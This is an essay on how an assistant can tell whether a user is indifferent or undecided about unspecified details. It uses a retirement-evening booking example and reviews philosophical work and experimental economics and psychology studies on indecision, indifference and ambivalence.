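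An assistant doesn't need to take sides, because neither side thinks Millie would be happy with spoiled milk. The satisfaction set has to contain what would count as what the user wanted overall, not simply whatever would please them. Grant and Phillips-Brown mention people who work to have their name live on after they die and expect no feeling of satisfaction from it. A user might also be delighted with a restaurant booking until the evening itself, when their vegetarian guests find nothing on the menu they can eat.

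Fara's point leaves the original argument intact, because that argument starts with an indifferent user and does not depend on inferring indifference from silence. An assistant that treats every detail missing from a request as unimportant will eventually book something that fits the request but that the user does not want, like the poisoned minnow.

Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, adds that nobody could list everything such a wish excludes. A person who says "I should smoke" has in mind an ordinary cigarette fairly soon, and has already ruled out cigarettes that are poisoned or covered in butter. Indefinitely many plans also differ only slightly from the speaker's, and a hearer can't work out exactly which one the speaker has. Buchanan considers this a serious problem for communication. An assistant's task is easier because it needs only one outcome from the user's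 set of acceptable outcomes and can avoid borderline cases. A well-reviewed Italian restaurant with a vegetarian menu and a room for 25 is likely to be in that set and in every closely similar one.

### When one detail depends on another

The argument assumed that the colour of the napkins makes no difference however the rest of the evening turns out. Indifference is rarely so unconditional. Suppose the user doesn't care about the napkins at a dinner, but would want a party decorated in the green of the colleague's football club. White napkins would then be wrong if the evening turned out to be a party.

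This complicates the satisfaction set without making it indeterminate. Assuming for now that the user would accept either a dinner or a party, the set includes dinners with napkins of any colour and parties with green ones. Gibbard's hyperplans already allow for this pattern, since they specify the permitted options separately for each circumstance. The assistant just has to check combinations of details.

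Even a detail that looks trivial can be unsettled if it depends on something the user has not decided. While the user is torn between the dinner and the party, there is no fact about whether white napkins will do, even though the user has no conflict about napkins. The assistant can wait to order napkins until the user has chosen between the two events, or it can order green ones, which are acceptable either way.

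Details that are each acceptable alone can also be unacceptable together. Suppose the user would be happy with white flowers, white candles, white tablecloths or white napkins, as long as the other three are colourful. If an assistant picks white for all four, the room will look set up for a funeral. If we start from a colourful room that the user likes, change the items to white one at a time, and the user rejects the final room, then one of the four changes must have taken the evening out of S. The user was not indifferent to that change. This is conditional indifference again, because each white item was acceptable only if the others were colourful.

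Small costs can also add up. Suppose the assistant finds a venue for £850 and adds 12 extras at £8 each, from place cards to a better brand of coffee. The total is £946, which is still under the limit. The user wouldn't have objected to any single extra, but minds paying £96 for things they didn't ask for. If they had been indifferent to each extra, transitivity would make the evening at £946 as good to them as the one at £850. It isn't, so at least one extra made the evening worse, by too little for the user to notice or complain about. An assistant can therefore overspend if it assumes that the user is indifferent to any choice too minor to ask about.

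In both examples, the assistant can catch the problem by checking the evening as a whole, but this check doesn't help when choices accumulate over many requests. Suppose the same user organises ten retirement evenings over several years, and the assistant picks the same pub each time. Every booking is in the satisfaction set for its own request. The user may still dislike the series, or may never have thought about it, since none of the requests was about it. Repeated picking can thus create an unformed detail even if the user was indifferent in each request taken alone. This problem doesn't arise in the candy example, because you may take only one.

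### Whether the user really doesn't care

It can be unclear how far a claim like "the user doesn't care about the napkins" extends. White, cream and blue are all fine, but black might seem gloomy to the user or might not bother them. Similarly, if the request says "about 20 people", a room for 22 fits and a room for 10 does not, but a room for 17 may be neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. S then has several possible boundaries, and there may be no fact about which one is the user's, even though the user isn't torn about anything.

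This is a counterexample to the last step of the argument unless vagueness is itself a kind of indecision, as MacFarlane thinks it is. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, he describes someone sorting apples who has settled on counting those over 84 mm across as large but hasn't settled what to call an apple of 78 mm. In his lectures, he supports this view with the way people talk about borderline cases. If Miguel is of medium height and in plain view, "I can't decide whether to count Miguel as tall" sounds natural, but "I can't tell whether Miguel is tall" does not. On this account, the user hasn't decided whether a room for 17 counts, so the edge is one more unsettled detail and the argument stands.

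That reply may be too convenient. Williams's *Vagueness as Indecision* (2016), which shares its title with MacFarlane's essay, examines the thesis that uncertainty about borderline cases is practical uncertainty about how to treat them. Buchanan argues that even if MacFarlane is right about vagueness, communication that leaves details open needs a separate account. MacFarlane considers a person who has decided that it doesn't matter where the line for "tall" falls. "Richard is tall" might then be neither true nor false for that person, although they have nothing left to decide. Someone who doesn't care where "about 20" ends could likewise leave open whether a room for 17 fits the request. That user has lost nothing, though, if all the guests fit in the room.

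It seems safer to admit that vague boundaries can also leave the question unanswered. Admitting this changes little, because white and cream napkins are inside S wherever its edge falls, and an assistant that knows the edge is unclear can avoid black.

Whether the user is indifferent can also be unclear because "doesn't care" is often a prediction about how the user would react. Almost any way of asking about napkins would get the same indifferent answer. But a user who is asked "Would you like place cards?" might say it makes no difference, then love them after seeing a sample with old photographs of the colleague. If the reaction depends on how the assistant presents the detail, there may be no fact about whether the user was indifferent beforehand.

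The opposite can happen with a detail that looks unsettled. Suppose the user has no preference yet between the private room and the busy restaurant, but would prefer the private room however they came to compare the two. If S depends on the user's present attitudes, there are still several candidates for S. If S depends on what the user would want after considering the options, there is only one, though nobody knows it yet. An unformed preference therefore leaves S indeterminate under both definitions only if it could form in more than one way.

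### An evening that suits either decision

An assistant can sometimes satisfy a request before the user has settled every detail. A village hall might have a dance floor next to a quiet room for conversation and speeches. If the hall would satisfy the user whichever way they decided, it belongs to every candidate set, and the assistant can book it before they decide.

| Booking | If the user settles on a dinner | If the user settles on a party | Did the assistant do what the user wanted? |
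|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet Italian restaurant | In the set | Outside | No answer yet |
| Bar with a band | Outside | In the set | No answer yet |
| Village hall with both rooms | In the set | In the set | Yes |
| Steakhouse with no vegetarian food | Outside | Outside | No |

The philosophers David Braun and Theodore Sider proposed a similar standard for assertions, under which a vague statement is good enough if it is true on every legitimate way of making it precise. MacFarlane objects that the standard demands too much. Suppose we know that Richard is between 190 and 195 cm tall, and the threshold for "tall" could lie anywhere from 185 to 195 cm. Under the standard, anyone who accepted "Richard is tall" would have to conclude that he is exactly 195 cm. This is a bad account of what people learn from a remark. But an assistant that uses an overly strict standard to choose a venue is merely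 being cautious, provided that some venue meets the standard.

People often rely on different readings of a sentence leading to the same outcome. In an example of Buchanan's, Chet is preparing for a party and tells Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." "Every beer" might mean the beer they bought at the shop, the beer they will serve or all the beer in the flat, and "the bucket" might mean the bucket with the ice or the bucket by the hot tub. Buchanan argues that Chet need not have meant any one of these, and attributes to such speakers "a certain generality and indifference". If all the descriptions pick out the same bottles and the same bucket, Tim can fetch a drink without knowing which was right. He would need to know more if some of the beer from the shop were still in the car.

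A common outcome is harder to find if the user wants the best available evening. As before, the dinner scores 8 for intimacy and 3 for fun, and the party scores 4 and 7. If the hall scores 7 and 6, and intimacy has weight w and fun 1 − w, the hall's total is 6 + w, against 3 + 5w for the dinner and 7 − 3w for the party. The hall wins whenever w is between one quarter and three quarters. A user who has narrowed w to between 0.4 and 0.6 would get the best evening from the hall whatever weight they settled on. If every weight from 0 to 1 is still open, no venue is always best. At 0.8, for example, the dinner beats the hall by 7 to 6.8. The assistant would then need to know whether this user would accept an evening that is good enough on both counts.

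A compromise can also lack what made each option attractive. The user may like the dinner partly because all 20 people would sit at one table, which won't happen if guests drift between two rooms. The dance floor may also be emptier if some guests leave it to talk. The hall is a common outcome only if the assistant has understood why the user finds each evening attractive, including reasons the user hasn't given.

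Even when no single venue suits both decisions, the assistant can do work that is useful for either. It can ask guests about their diets, agree a date with the colleague's partner and find venues with free cancellation. Bratman's partial plans work in much the same way, since a person can act on the settled parts while leaving others for later.

### "You decide"

A user who is tired of going back and forth may tell the assistant "You decide" but still care which evening it chooses. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) lists delegating to others and picking as separate strategies for reducing the burden of making decisions. Delegating the choice hasn't changed how the user sees the two evenings. A free dessert still wouldn't settle the matter for them, and they may feel some regret about the party when the dinner is confirmed.

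The user has settled who will choose. MacFarlane remarks that "flip a coin" is a course of action in its own right, different from buying Crest and from buying Colgate. Handing the choice to an assistant is also a separate course of action, and a user can firmly decide on it while still torn about the evenings.

Delegation can therefore make up for the missing fact, but how depends on what the user has delegated. If "you decide" means "I'll accept whichever you book", both evenings are now in the satisfaction set, and the assistant can toss a coin. If it means "work out which would be better", the assistant has to consider what it knows about the colleague and the guests. If this user has mentioned that the colleague wears a hearing aid and struggles with background noise, an assistant that tosses a coin and books the bar with the band has not done what the user asked. "You decide" is itself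 underspecified, but careful weighing is acceptable on either reading.

Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that in rational choice theory no choice is difficult in principle, and only the calculation can be hard. A user with a complete ranking of the options could delegate only that calculation, and another person with the same ranking could check the result. A conflicted user asks the assistant to weigh considerations that nobody has weighed yet. There may be no correct result to compare the assistant's choice with, although the assistant can still make the choice in better or worse ways.

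The permission also has limits the user doesn't state. "You decide" covers the choice between the dinner and the party but not the steakhouse, for the same reason that Fiona's wish for a fish doesn't cover the minnow.

### The claim that remains

If the outcome belongs to some candidate sets but not others, and the user has not authorised the assistant to settle the difference, it is indeterminate whether the assistant did what the user wanted. Most such cases come from unsettled details, though not every unsettled detail produces one, and a few come from vague boundaries. Indifference doesn't produce them if the user is indifferent about the evening as a whole and not just about each detail taken alone.

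In the napkin case, the assistant still depends on the fact that any colour will do for the user, and the user's silence about napkins is not enough to establish that.

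## What choice experiments reveal about indecision

In theory, adding a small bonus such as a free dessert to one option settles the choice for an indifferent user but may not change anything for an undecided one. Economists have looked for such differences in *incentivised* experiments, in which subjects' answers affect what they take home. Besides picking one option, subjects can pay to postpone the choice, accept several options or choose a random draw. Experimenters treat these responses as signs of indecision or indifference, but people can also postpone because they expect to learn more, or choose the draw because they enjoy it.

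### Paying to postpone

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, combined postponement with the small-improvement test. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues describe the design in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. Subjects could commit at once to either a slightly improved lottery or a slightly improved sure sum of money, or they could wait a week and then choose between the original lottery and the original sum. Our user would face a similar choice if booking tonight added a free dessert to the dinner or a free cocktail to the party, and waiting until next week kept both evenings available without the extras.

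Subjects who wait give up a bonus whichever option they end up with, so a subject who is indifferent between the two options should commit, and so should one who prefers either of them. Choosing to wait therefore suggests that a subject can't yet rank the two. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

But a subject who would take the lottery today may wait in case an unexpected bill next week makes the cash more useful. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that the conclusion depends on assuming a link between indecision and the wish to keep options open.

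Costa-Gomes and colleagues used headphones in their two experiments, which had 161 and 121 subjects after exclusions. The five headsets cost about the same but were hard to compare, since some were basic models from famous brands while a wireless one came from a brand that few people knew. Subjects saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, and the other could click "I'm not choosing now". A computer then drew one menu for each subject, who made a final choice from it, and one subject in four won the chosen headset. Winners also received £7 in the first experiment and £8 in the second. This was reduced by £1 or 50p if they had postponed on that menu, and by £4 or £6 if they had changed their mind.

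About a third of the subjects who could postpone did so at least once, and these people postponed on nearly half of their menus. Gerasimou's model, in which undecided people decline to choose, explained the decisions of 81% of them better than a complete ranking did.

People also postponed when the menu in the first experiment offered only one headset. Of the 147 people in the free-choice group who had passed a comprehension quiz, 58 clicked "I'm not choosing now" on at least one of these menus. They may have disliked the headset or clicked without thinking, but about two in five people postponed at least once for a reason other than indecision between headsets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 people and report that the main results hold with them included.

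The evidence that people postponed to learn more is weaker. In the first experiment, subjects could try out the headsets on their drawn menu before the final choice. In the second, they received no new information but postponed about as often. But the second experiment charged half as much for postponing, so some people in the first may have been paying for the chance to listen. Subjects were no more likely to postpone when menus were larger, which is evidence against overload as the cause.

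Subjects who postponed scored higher on a questionnaire about everyday indecisiveness, averaging 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for the rest. High scorers were also more likely to contradict themselves when they couldn't postpone, for example by choosing A over B in one menu and B over A in another. In the top third of scores, 47% of those who had to choose from every menu avoided such contradictions, compared with 78% of those who could postpone. In the bottom third, the figures were 70% and 72%.

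Across all subjects, 57% of those forced to choose and 71% of those free to postpone never contradicted themselves. Part of this gap arises because people who postpone have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Subtracting the share of random choosers who would have avoided contradictions by luck reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4.

### Ticking more than one option

Subjects in the headset experiments could pick only one headset per menu, so their choices couldn't show that they liked two equally. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let subjects tick as many options as they wanted. This design comes closest to separating indifference from indecision directly, because people can respond differently to each.

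The analysis covers 273 subjects, who each saw 50 menus of two to four options. Every option was a pair of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop or restaurants. Half the subjects had to tick something on each menu, and the others could also select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, a computer drew one menu for each subject, and everyone received gift cards and cash.

| What the subject did on the drawn menu | What the subject received |
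|---|---|
| Ticked some options and finally took one of them | That pair of cards and £2.40 |
| Ticked some options but finally took another | That pair of cards and £1.20 |
| Declined to choose, then had to choose at the end | That pair of cards and £2.10 |
| Ticked everything | A random pair of cards and £2.40 |

Someone who is equally happy with any card loses nothing by ticking them all, but someone with a favourite risks missing out on it. An undecided subject can postpone the choice at a cost of 30p.

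On menus with two options, subjects who could decline ticked one option 75% of the time, ticked both 14% of the time and declined 12% of the time. Subjects who couldn't decline ticked one option 84% of the time and both 16% of the time. The second group's extra answers were mostly single ticks. If the two groups were otherwise alike, most people who are undecided but have to answer pick one option, and an observer would mistake this for a preference. The comparison is rough because the groups were different people, tested months or years apart.

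A single tick doesn't rule out indifference either. A subject who likes both pairs of cards equally loses nothing by ticking only one. According to Gerasimou, Elias Bouacida (2018) dealt with this by paying subjects a little more for each extra option they ticked. The payment gives indifferent subjects a reason to tick both, but it may also persuade subjects with a slight preference to do the same.

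Gerasimou then looked for the ranking that best explained each subject's 50 decisions, including rankings with gaps. On each menu, he compared the set C of ticked options with the set M that a ranking predicts, using

J = 1 − |C ∩ M| / |C ∪ M|,

where the vertical bars count the options in a set. If a ranking predicts white and cream napkins and the user ticks only white, J is ½. If the user ticks only blue, J is 1. Gerasimou treats a subject as well explained if the total over the 50 menus is at most 5. Among 10,000 simulated subjects who chose at random, none scored below 13.

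According to the study's data release (Gerasimou, 2026), a complete ranking explained the choices of 33% of subjects well, and a ranking with gaps explained those of another 22%, about 55% in all. Among the 135 subjects who could decline to choose, a complete ranking was the best model for 30. A model in which undecided people decline was best for 37, and one in which they accept any option that no other option beats was best for 7.

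Nearly 80% of the subjects whose choices were well explained were indifferent between at least two of the six gift cards. Rankings with gaps often contained indifference too, so the same person can be indifferent between some cards and undecided between others. An assistant therefore can't classify a user as simply indifferent or undecided.

The results are less stable than the overall figures suggest. When Gerasimou analysed the first and last 25 decisions separately, the same model was best in both halves and overall for 50 of the 77 well-explained subjects in the forced group, but for only 15 of the 74 in the free group. Another 17 of those 74 best fitted a ranking with gaps in the first half and a complete ranking in the second, though they had learned nothing new about the cards. Each half contains less data, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. But if some subjects were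 forming their preferences as they chose, the experiment helped shape the preferences it was supposed to measure.

Subjects could also tick everything because they enjoy a random draw. Gerasimou identified seven people who ticked everything unusually often and whose choices none of the models explained. Another 21 subjects whose choices were unexplained mostly picked options near the top of the list, as people do when they stop at the first acceptable option.

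### Leaving the choice to chance

A person who is indifferent between two options has no reason to object to a coin toss or to pay for one. Several experiments therefore test whether people leave a choice to chance more often than indifference can explain, and whether they pay to do so.

Cettolin and Riedl used two urns with 100 red and black balls each. Subjects knew the mix in Urn A but not in Urn B. They named a winning colour, then chose an urn, and won €15 if that colour was drawn from it. They did this 21 times, with Urn A changing by five balls each time, from all red to all black. Each time, they could instead select "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would choose for them.

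The changes to Urn A work like the bonus in the small-improvement test. If a subject who wins on red is equally happy with Urn B and an Urn A that has 50 red balls, they should prefer Urn A when it has 55. An indifferent subject should therefore select the middle option, "I am indifferent", at most once, but about half the subjects selected it several times. Cettolin and Riedl interpret this as indecision, which means an assistant that took the answer literally would have mistaken indecision for indifference.

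To check whether the subjects were careless or didn't notice a difference of five balls, Cettolin and Riedl ran a version with a sure payment in place of Urn B. Hardly anyone selected the middle option more than once in that version. The original pattern persisted when Urn B had a larger prize.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), the published version of this research, Cettolin and Riedl looked more closely at the people who had repeatedly left the choice to chance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that about half of them always refused to pay a small amount for the random device, and about a third were always willing to pay. Cettolin and Riedl count those who refused as undecided and those who were willing to pay as having a taste for randomising.

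In *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, Ong and Qiu (2023) treat paying to randomize a choice as a sign of indecision. They ran eight sessions with 192 subjects, who played a game about dividing €20. A proposer offers a split, and if the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. A receiver offered €4 may want the money but resent the unfair split. Receivers first accepted or rejected each possible offer. They could then replace each answer with a probability, such as a 40% chance of accepting. Finally, they said whether they would pay various fees, from nothing to €2, to use the probability instead of their original answer.

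Most of the receivers (86.5%) chose to randomise for at least two offers. Of those, 66% were willing to pay for it, and they offered to pay more when the chance of accepting was near one half. In a 2017 version of the study with 100 subjects, people also took longer over answers that left something to chance.

Whether an undecided person pays for a coin toss depends on how they choose when they can't rank the options. In the earlier example, the dinner scores 8 for intimacy and 3 for fun, and the party scores 4 and 7, so a fair coin toss between them averages 6 and 5. Ong and Qiu assume that undecided people are cautious and judge each option by its worst score. That score is 3 for the dinner, 4 for the party and 5 for the toss, so a cautious user would pay something for the toss. The best lottery for this user gives the dinner a three-in-eight chance, which makes both average scores 5.5.

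An undecided user who isn't cautious in this way has no such reason to pay. The toss is more intimate than the party but less fun, so the user can't rank it against the party either. A toss between white and cream napkins scores the same as either colour, so neither kind of user would pay for it. Willingness to pay is therefore evidence against indifference, but a refusal is compatible with both indifference and indecision. Cettolin and Riedl can interpret a refusal as indecision only because their subjects had already left the choice to chance too often to be indifferent.

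People who pay for the draw may still have a settled preference. Some may enjoy the draw itself. In Ong and Qiu's game, a receiver might think a 30% chance of rejection is the right punishment for a slightly unfair offer, and so know exactly what they want. Ong and Qiu cite experiments in which people gave up part of their own chance of winning to make a procedure fairer. They argue that regret can't explain their own results, because receivers know exactly what they will get if they accept or reject.

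### Telling indecision from hedging

The cautious user in the example pays for the toss to *hedge*, that is, to avoid doing badly on either score. Someone with a complete ranking can also want to hedge, so experimenters need to rule out hedging before they can attribute randomising to indecision.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed an experiment for this purpose. Subjects saw two shapes of similar size and could bet that the left one was larger, bet that the right one was, or choose any mix of the two bets. A correct bet won a fixed sum. For each bet, subjects also stated what chance of winning the same sum in an ordinary lottery they would value equally, giving either a single number or a range.

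The experimenters then picked a lottery at random. If its chance of winning was above the subject's range, the subject got the lottery, and if it was below, the subject got the bet. If it was inside the range, a fair draw decided between the two. A subject who stated a range therefore accepted a coin toss between the bet and any lottery inside it.

Someone who simply estimates probabilities gives each of the two bets a number, and the numbers add up to 1. If both are 0.5, the person is indifferent and may mix the bets. Under a standard theory of caution about unknown odds, the numbers can add up to less than 1, and the person may mix the bets as a hedge.

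Halevy and colleagues give the example of a subject who states the range 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets and mixes them equally. Some arithmetic shows why a taste for hedging can't explain this. Take a lottery with a 54% chance of winning. By stating these ranges, the subject accepts a coin toss between this lottery and the left bet, and another between it and the right bet, when they could have had the lottery for certain. A person with a complete ranking who likes to hedge should find an equal mix of the two tosses at least as good as the lottery. That mix consists of the lottery half the time, the left bet a quarter of the time and the right bet a quarter of the time. One of the bets must be correct, so together they win half the time, and the overall chance of winning is

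½ × 0.54 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.52.

The subject would have to consider a 52% chance of a prize at least as good as a 54% chance of the same prize. Halevy and colleagues conclude that such answers suggest the subject cannot rank the options.

Many of the choices made by Halevy and colleagues' subjects fitted the simple account with one probability per bet. The choices that did not fit it almost never fitted the standard theories of caution either, and often did not fit any complete ranking that allows for hedging. The same person could make such choices in some rounds but not in others. Halevy and colleagues call their estimate of indecision conservative because they attribute behaviour to indecision only when a very general class of complete rankings cannot explain it. They also criticise the experiments with postponement because time passes between the two decisions, so subjects may change their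 minds, learn something or want flexibility.

Their subjects, however, were undecided about a matter of fact, since everyone would rather bet on the larger shape. Subjects in Cettolin and Riedl's urn experiment were also undecided about a matter of fact. A user could know every fact and still be torn between options. The experiments with headsets, gift cards and unfair offers come closer to that situation, but they rule out fewer alternative explanations.

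### Changing the answer

An undecided person may also give different answers to the same question. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked subjects to choose between the same lotteries three times and told them the questions were repeated. Subjects often changed their answers anyway, and according to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, many would pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. Halevy and colleagues add that subjects switched more on questions they found hard.

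Switching answers when a question is repeated doesn't by itself show whether a user is indifferent or undecided. A user who doesn't care about napkins may say white on Monday and cream on Tuesday, and a user who can't decide between a dinner and a party may ask for one and then the other. A user with a firm preference may also switch by clicking the wrong box. Subjects who know the question is being repeated and still pay for a random choice are unlikely to be merely careless or indifferent, but they may enjoy variety or the random draw itself.

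Experimenters can discourage careless switching by charging subjects to switch, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues did in their headset experiment. But an undecided subject may then stick to the first answer to avoid the charge, which would look like a consistent preference.

### What an assistant could observe

An assistant can copy the tick boxes almost exactly. It might send the user a list of venues with the instruction "Tick every venue I may book without asking you again" and a separate box for "I haven't decided". Because the user may get any venue they tick, a user with a favourite has a reason not to tick everything. The assistant should still not assume that an unticked venue is unacceptable, because a user who would be happy with three venues may stop after ticking one.

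A user's failure to reply is harder to interpret than a subject's refusal to choose in Gerasimou's experiment. Gerasimou kept everyone in the laboratory for at least 50 minutes so that nobody could leave early by rushing, and subjects who declined to choose had to click a button that could cost them money. A user who ignores a question about napkins may not care, may be torn or may be busy. If a user pays £20 to hold both venues until Friday, the assistant can be fairly sure that the choice matters to them. But the user may have a clear preference that depends on how many guests accept, so the assistant would have to ask what they are waiting for.

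The time a user takes to reply is also a poor guide. On menus with two options, Gerasimou's subjects took about 6 seconds on average both when they ticked one option and when they declined to choose. On menus with four, they took 9 seconds to tick one and almost 13 to decline. Ticking several options took longer than ticking one, perhaps partly because it required more clicks. An assistant also doesn't know whether the user spent the whole time thinking about the question.

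A free offer to toss a coin reveals little, because an indifferent user and an undecided one may both accept. Few users would pay their own assistant to toss one, so ordinary discounts are a more natural test. Suppose the Italian restaurant takes £50 off bookings made today, and the bar with the band made a similar offer last week. A user who hesitated both times is probably not indifferent, unless they don't care about saving £50, as may be the case when their firm is paying.

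Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2024) let subjects delegate choices to an algorithm, a setup close to using an assistant. Halevy and colleagues object that truthful answers were not guaranteed to give subjects the best result, and that subjects could not train the algorithm to randomise for them. A user who says "you decide" to an assistant is in a similar position.

An assistant also sees far fewer choices. The experimenters needed 26 or 50 decisions about the same few products to fit a ranking to one person, and Gerasimou still could not explain the choices of almost half his subjects. The user organising a retirement evening will choose a venue once. An assistant that orders the same person's lunch every day could collect as many choices as the experimenters did, but the person's appetite and the menu change, so a switch from soup to salad would be weak evidence of either indifference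 or indecision.

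## What people mean by a neutral, no-preference or undecided answer

Subjects in the experiments with headsets and gift cards could lose money by misreporting what they wanted, but a user faces no such penalty for giving an assistant a careless answer. Users may write "no preference" or "not sure", or pick the middle of a rating scale, whether they are indifferent, are conflicted or have not yet formed a preference. Psychologists have studied this ambiguity for decades, mostly with questionnaires on topics such as hamburgers and abortion.

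### Rating the good and the bad separately

Suppose the assistant asks the user to rate parts of the evening on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". The user puts white napkins in the middle because they have no feelings about them. They also put the party in the middle, because it would be great fun but too loud for conversation. Psychologists call the attitude to the party *ambivalence*, meaning strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing. *Mixed feelings* (Schneider and Schwarz, 2017) gives the example of a pecan pie that tastes wonderful but has far too many calories. Someone who rates the pie in the middle may be trying to reflect both facts.

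In 1972, the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed asking two questions instead of one. People rate how good something is while ignoring the bad, then how bad it is while ignoring the good. If P is the positive rating and N the negative one, Kaplan's measure of ambivalence is

(P + N) − |P − N|,

which always equals twice the smaller rating. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995) used the average in place of the sum:

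(P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

The average rises with the strength of the two reactions, and the subtraction lowers the score if one is much stronger than the other. The table applies both formulas to ratings from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very").

| What the user rates | Good | Bad | Good minus bad | Kaplan | Thompson, Zanna and Griffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White napkins | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Lively party | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
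| Italian restaurant | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Village hall | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The napkins and the party both balance to neutral, but either formula gives them different scores. But a low score doesn't show that the user is indifferent. The second formula gives the village hall the same score as the napkins, even though the user clearly leans towards the hall. An assistant would therefore have to keep the two ratings as well as the score.

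Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, show that a neutral rating on a single scale can hide mixed feelings. In a pilot study, 39 people rated the words "robot" and "stapler" from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). Robots averaged 4.03 and staplers 4.10. The ratings were about equally spread out, so enthusiasts and critics of robots were probably not just cancelling each other out. In the main experiment, 45 people again rated the two alike on a single scale but reported much more ambivalence and arousal about robots than about staplers. Stapels and Eyssel also describe an earlier experiment in which people rated 29 photographs from a standard collection as neutral on a single scale, yet the photographs varied widely in how much conflict they caused.

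These measures rate one option at a time, but the user has to choose between two. A user torn between two restaurants they love without reservation would rate each one 5 for good and 1 for bad. A user with mixed feelings about the party could still choose it easily if the dinner is clearly worse. To apply Kaplan's idea to the choice, the assistant could ask how strong the user's reasons are for preferring the dinner to the party, and then how strong their reasons are for preferring the party. High ratings on both questions would suggest conflict.

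Two low ratings would be harder to interpret. Someone who doesn't care about napkin colour would answer 1 and 1 because they have no strong reasons for either colour. But someone who has never thought about whether to book a private room would give the same ratings, because they have no reasons yet. So two ratings can separate indifference from conflict, but not from an unformed preference.

### How conflicted people feel

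Psychologists can also ask people directly how conflicted they are. Priester and Petty (1996) tested whether the formulas predict the answers in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*. In their first experiment, 323 students rated their positive and negative reactions to six or seven topics, including legalised abortion, White Castle hamburgers, neutral-toned wall paint and their own mother. They also rated how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt about each topic, about half an hour earlier or later.

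All five existing formulas predicted how torn people felt, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.44. The best, Thompson, Zanna and Griffin's, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The number and strength of someone's reasons on each side are therefore an imperfect guide to how torn they feel.

None of the formulas predicted the shape of the relationship, either. Felt ambivalence rose steeply with the first few reactions on the weaker side and then levelled off. The number of reactions on the stronger side mattered only when the weaker side had almost none. Priester and Petty found the same pattern in two further experiments. A total of 151 students read about invented people with up to seven good and seven bad traits, such as "loyal" and "greedy". Because the experimenters chose the traits, these results show that the mixture of good and bad caused the ambivalence.

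They summarised the pattern in a new formula,

A = 5C^p − D^(1/C),

where C is the number of reactions on the weaker side and D the number on the stronger side, with 1 added to each, and p is about 0.4. Suppose the user sees five good things about the party and nothing bad. Then C is 1, D is 6, and the score is −1. A single drawback raises it to about 4.1. A fifth drawback, added to four, raises it only from about 8.1 to 8.9. A user who has just one reservation may therefore report a good deal of conflict.

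The formula also gives a fairly high score to people who know very little. The score is 3 for one good trait and −1 for five, with no bad traits in either case. Priester and Petty suggest that people who have heard one good thing may suspect there are bad things too. They may also be uncertain, and the questionnaire measures indecision and conflict together without separating them. So a user who says "I'm in two minds about the private room" may have weighed it up at length or may know only that it exists.

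Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, compared the formulas with a direct question by having 100 German students each read four traits of an imaginary fellow student, of which zero to four were negative. Every measure gave the highest average score to the even mixture of two good and two bad traits, but the mix of traits explained only 12% to 21% of the variation in any measure. The direct question reliably separated the even mixture from an uneven one, but not an uneven mixture from a purely good or bad description. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin's formula did the reverse. An assistant could reasonably ask both kinds of question if the decision were important enough.

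### Watching people make up their minds

People may not know how conflicted they are, or may not want to say. Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues (2015), in *The path of ambivalence*, looked for signs of conflict in hand movements instead. Forty-nine students saw a word on a screen and moved the mouse from the bottom centre to "positive" in one top corner or "negative" in the other. People tend to have mixed feelings about four of the words, including "euthanasia" and "alcohol". Eight others, such as "sunshine" and "disgust", were one-sided.

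The measure of conflict was how far the path bent away from a straight line towards the answer the person didn't choose. On a screen two units wide, the largest bend averaged 0.55 for the ambivalent words and 0.33 for the one-sided ones. Answers to the ambivalent words also took longer, about 1.48 seconds compared with 1.27.

This result shows that opposing evaluations affect how people answer, but it doesn't yet give a test for conflict. The bend did not correlate with people's own reports of ambivalence or with how long they took. More importantly, the experiment did not include neutral words, so it could not compare conflict with indifference. Someone who has no view about staplers and has to call them positive or negative might also trace a bent path across the screen. An assistant that receives typed messages doesn't see these movements.

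### Other reasons for a middle answer

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) that many more people choose a middle position when the question offers one than volunteer it when it doesn't. An assistant that puts a "no preference" button under every question will probably get more of those answers too, some of them from users who would have named a preference if they had seen only the substantive options.

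People also use the midpoint to avoid admitting that they have no opinion. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith (2014) asked survey respondents who had chosen "neither/nor" what they meant. Most meant "I don't know". *Beyond the bipolar* (2025) reports that other people who choose the midpoint say they have mixed feelings. A midpoint answer can therefore come from someone who is indifferent, has mixed feelings or has not formed an opinion. A separate "I haven't decided" button would help, though some users will still choose the neutral answer to avoid looking unprepared.

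Others choose the middle because they think it is the right position. In *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality*, Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure this tendency and studied it in seven samples totalling 1,873 people. People with a strong preference for neutrality tended to have neutral or ambivalent attitudes in general and to be nearer the political centre. They also preferred other people with neutral views, and were biased in how they responded to messages that the researchers had arbitrarily labelled moderate or extreme.

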